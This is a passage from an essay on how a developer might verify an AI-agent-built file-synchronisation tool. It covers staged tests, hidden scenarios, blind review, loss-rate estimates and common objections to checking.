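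The first rule is not enough by itself, because a program that deletes everything would also leave two identical folders. The developer also decides who will test each stage and which result will stop the work. The hours below are rough estimates for a small tool.

| Stage | Who or what tests it | Result that stops the work | Developer's hours | Others' hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any code | Four people who move files between computers | Fewer than two agree to try it | 5 | 2 |
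| Copying in one direction | Comparison with rsync, an established copying program | Any difference that the rules don't explain | 2 | 0 |
| Synchronising in both directions | Random sequences of edits, deletions and lost connections | Any lost file | 8 | 0 |
| Hidden tests | Twenty scenarios that a friend writes from the rules | Any lost file, or more than two failures | 1 | 4 |
| Blind review | Two programmers from outside the project | A repeatable way to lose a file | 2 | 6 |
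| Early release | Three users, for four weeks | Any lost file, or fewer than two people still using it | 6 | 3 |
| Total | | | 24 | 15 |

The first conversations can end the project if they show that the tool is unwanted. If building the tool would take 120 hours, spending 5 hours on them is worthwhile if the chance of preventing an unwanted tool is more than 1 in 24. In the later stages, if a file is lost, the agents add no features until they have fixed the cause and the tests have run again.

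The third stage is the most demanding. Suppose a random sequence of 40 steps ends with a missing file. The testing software removes the steps that aren't needed to reproduce the failure, which leaves three: disconnect the computers, edit the same file on both, and reconnect them. The developer finds in the code that the program keeps whichever version has the later time stamp, which breaks the second rule. The agent fixes this, and the three steps become a permanent test. If time stamps cause another loss, the developer stops patching and has the agents redesign how the program detects changes.

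Naziri and colleagues needed about 30 minutes, with a model's help, to write the code that connects their tests to each type of program. They paid about $2.20 per feature to have an agent write the tests. The developer might spend another two and a half hours on the generator and on checking that the tests match the rules. Sorting 30 failures at 10 minutes each takes 5 hours, and perhaps 9 of those failures will be real.

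After 100,000 sequences without a lost file, the true loss rate could still be about 3 in 100,000. If the sequences are no harsher than real use, someone who synchronises 100 times a day, or 36,500 times a year, could lose about one file a year. A million sequences without a loss would reduce that to about one file in nine years, and running them would take mostly machine time.

The friend keeps the hidden scenarios on their own computer and replaces each one after explaining a failure. The programmers review only the code that deletes or overwrites files. They see two unlabelled versions, one of which has a planted fault. If they miss the fault, their approval of the other version means little. Finally, the three users try the tool on copies of their folders. The tool records a digital fingerprint of every file before and after each run, so that lost data triggers an error message instead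 of going unnoticed.

### Objections to checking

The most common complaint is that checks slow down exploration. In this design they take 24 of the developer's 144 hours, or 17%, and the people who help spend another 15 hours. That is far too much for an idea that may be dropped within a week. A developer can explore without these checks and start them when the work involves other people's files or the prototype enters its second week. Automatic checks can save time, as they did for Carlini's agents, which were stuck until they could compare their work with GCC, but waiting for reviewers and users does slow a project down.

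Reviewers also disagree. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their projects had once accepted. At that rate, a single rejection is weak evidence against a change, but three independent reviewers would all reject a good one only about 3% of the time. The design above depends less on opinions because reviewers look for a repeatable way to lose a file, and one such demonstration is enough even if everyone else approves.

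A more serious objection is that existing standards can reject something new and better. In a small example from the Bun rewrite, one test required the program to report an error when it read a file with 25,000 levels of nesting. The new version failed because it used memory more efficiently and could read the file. Kling's requirement of identical output would have ruled out any improvement to the output. Lattner makes the general point that nobody has a test suite for an idea that does not exist yet.

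Developers can reduce this problem by testing what the work achieves instead of how closely it resembles earlier work. FunSearch, a system described in *Science at LLM Speed*, had a language model write programs for mathematical problems, scored only their results, and found new solutions. The file-synchronisation rules likewise forbid losing files but let the agents invent a new way to prevent it. This doesn't help when nobody can yet measure the benefit, as with a new programming language. Its inventor may have to work for years without much outside support, and a premature check could lead people to abandon a good idea.

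Small private tools often need none of these checks, because their owners test them by using them. But a tool with few users can still be risky. A private synchronisation tool can delete ten years of photographs as easily as a public one. Its owner could skip the reviewers and users, but should keep a separate backup and the two automatic stages, which take about 10 hours.
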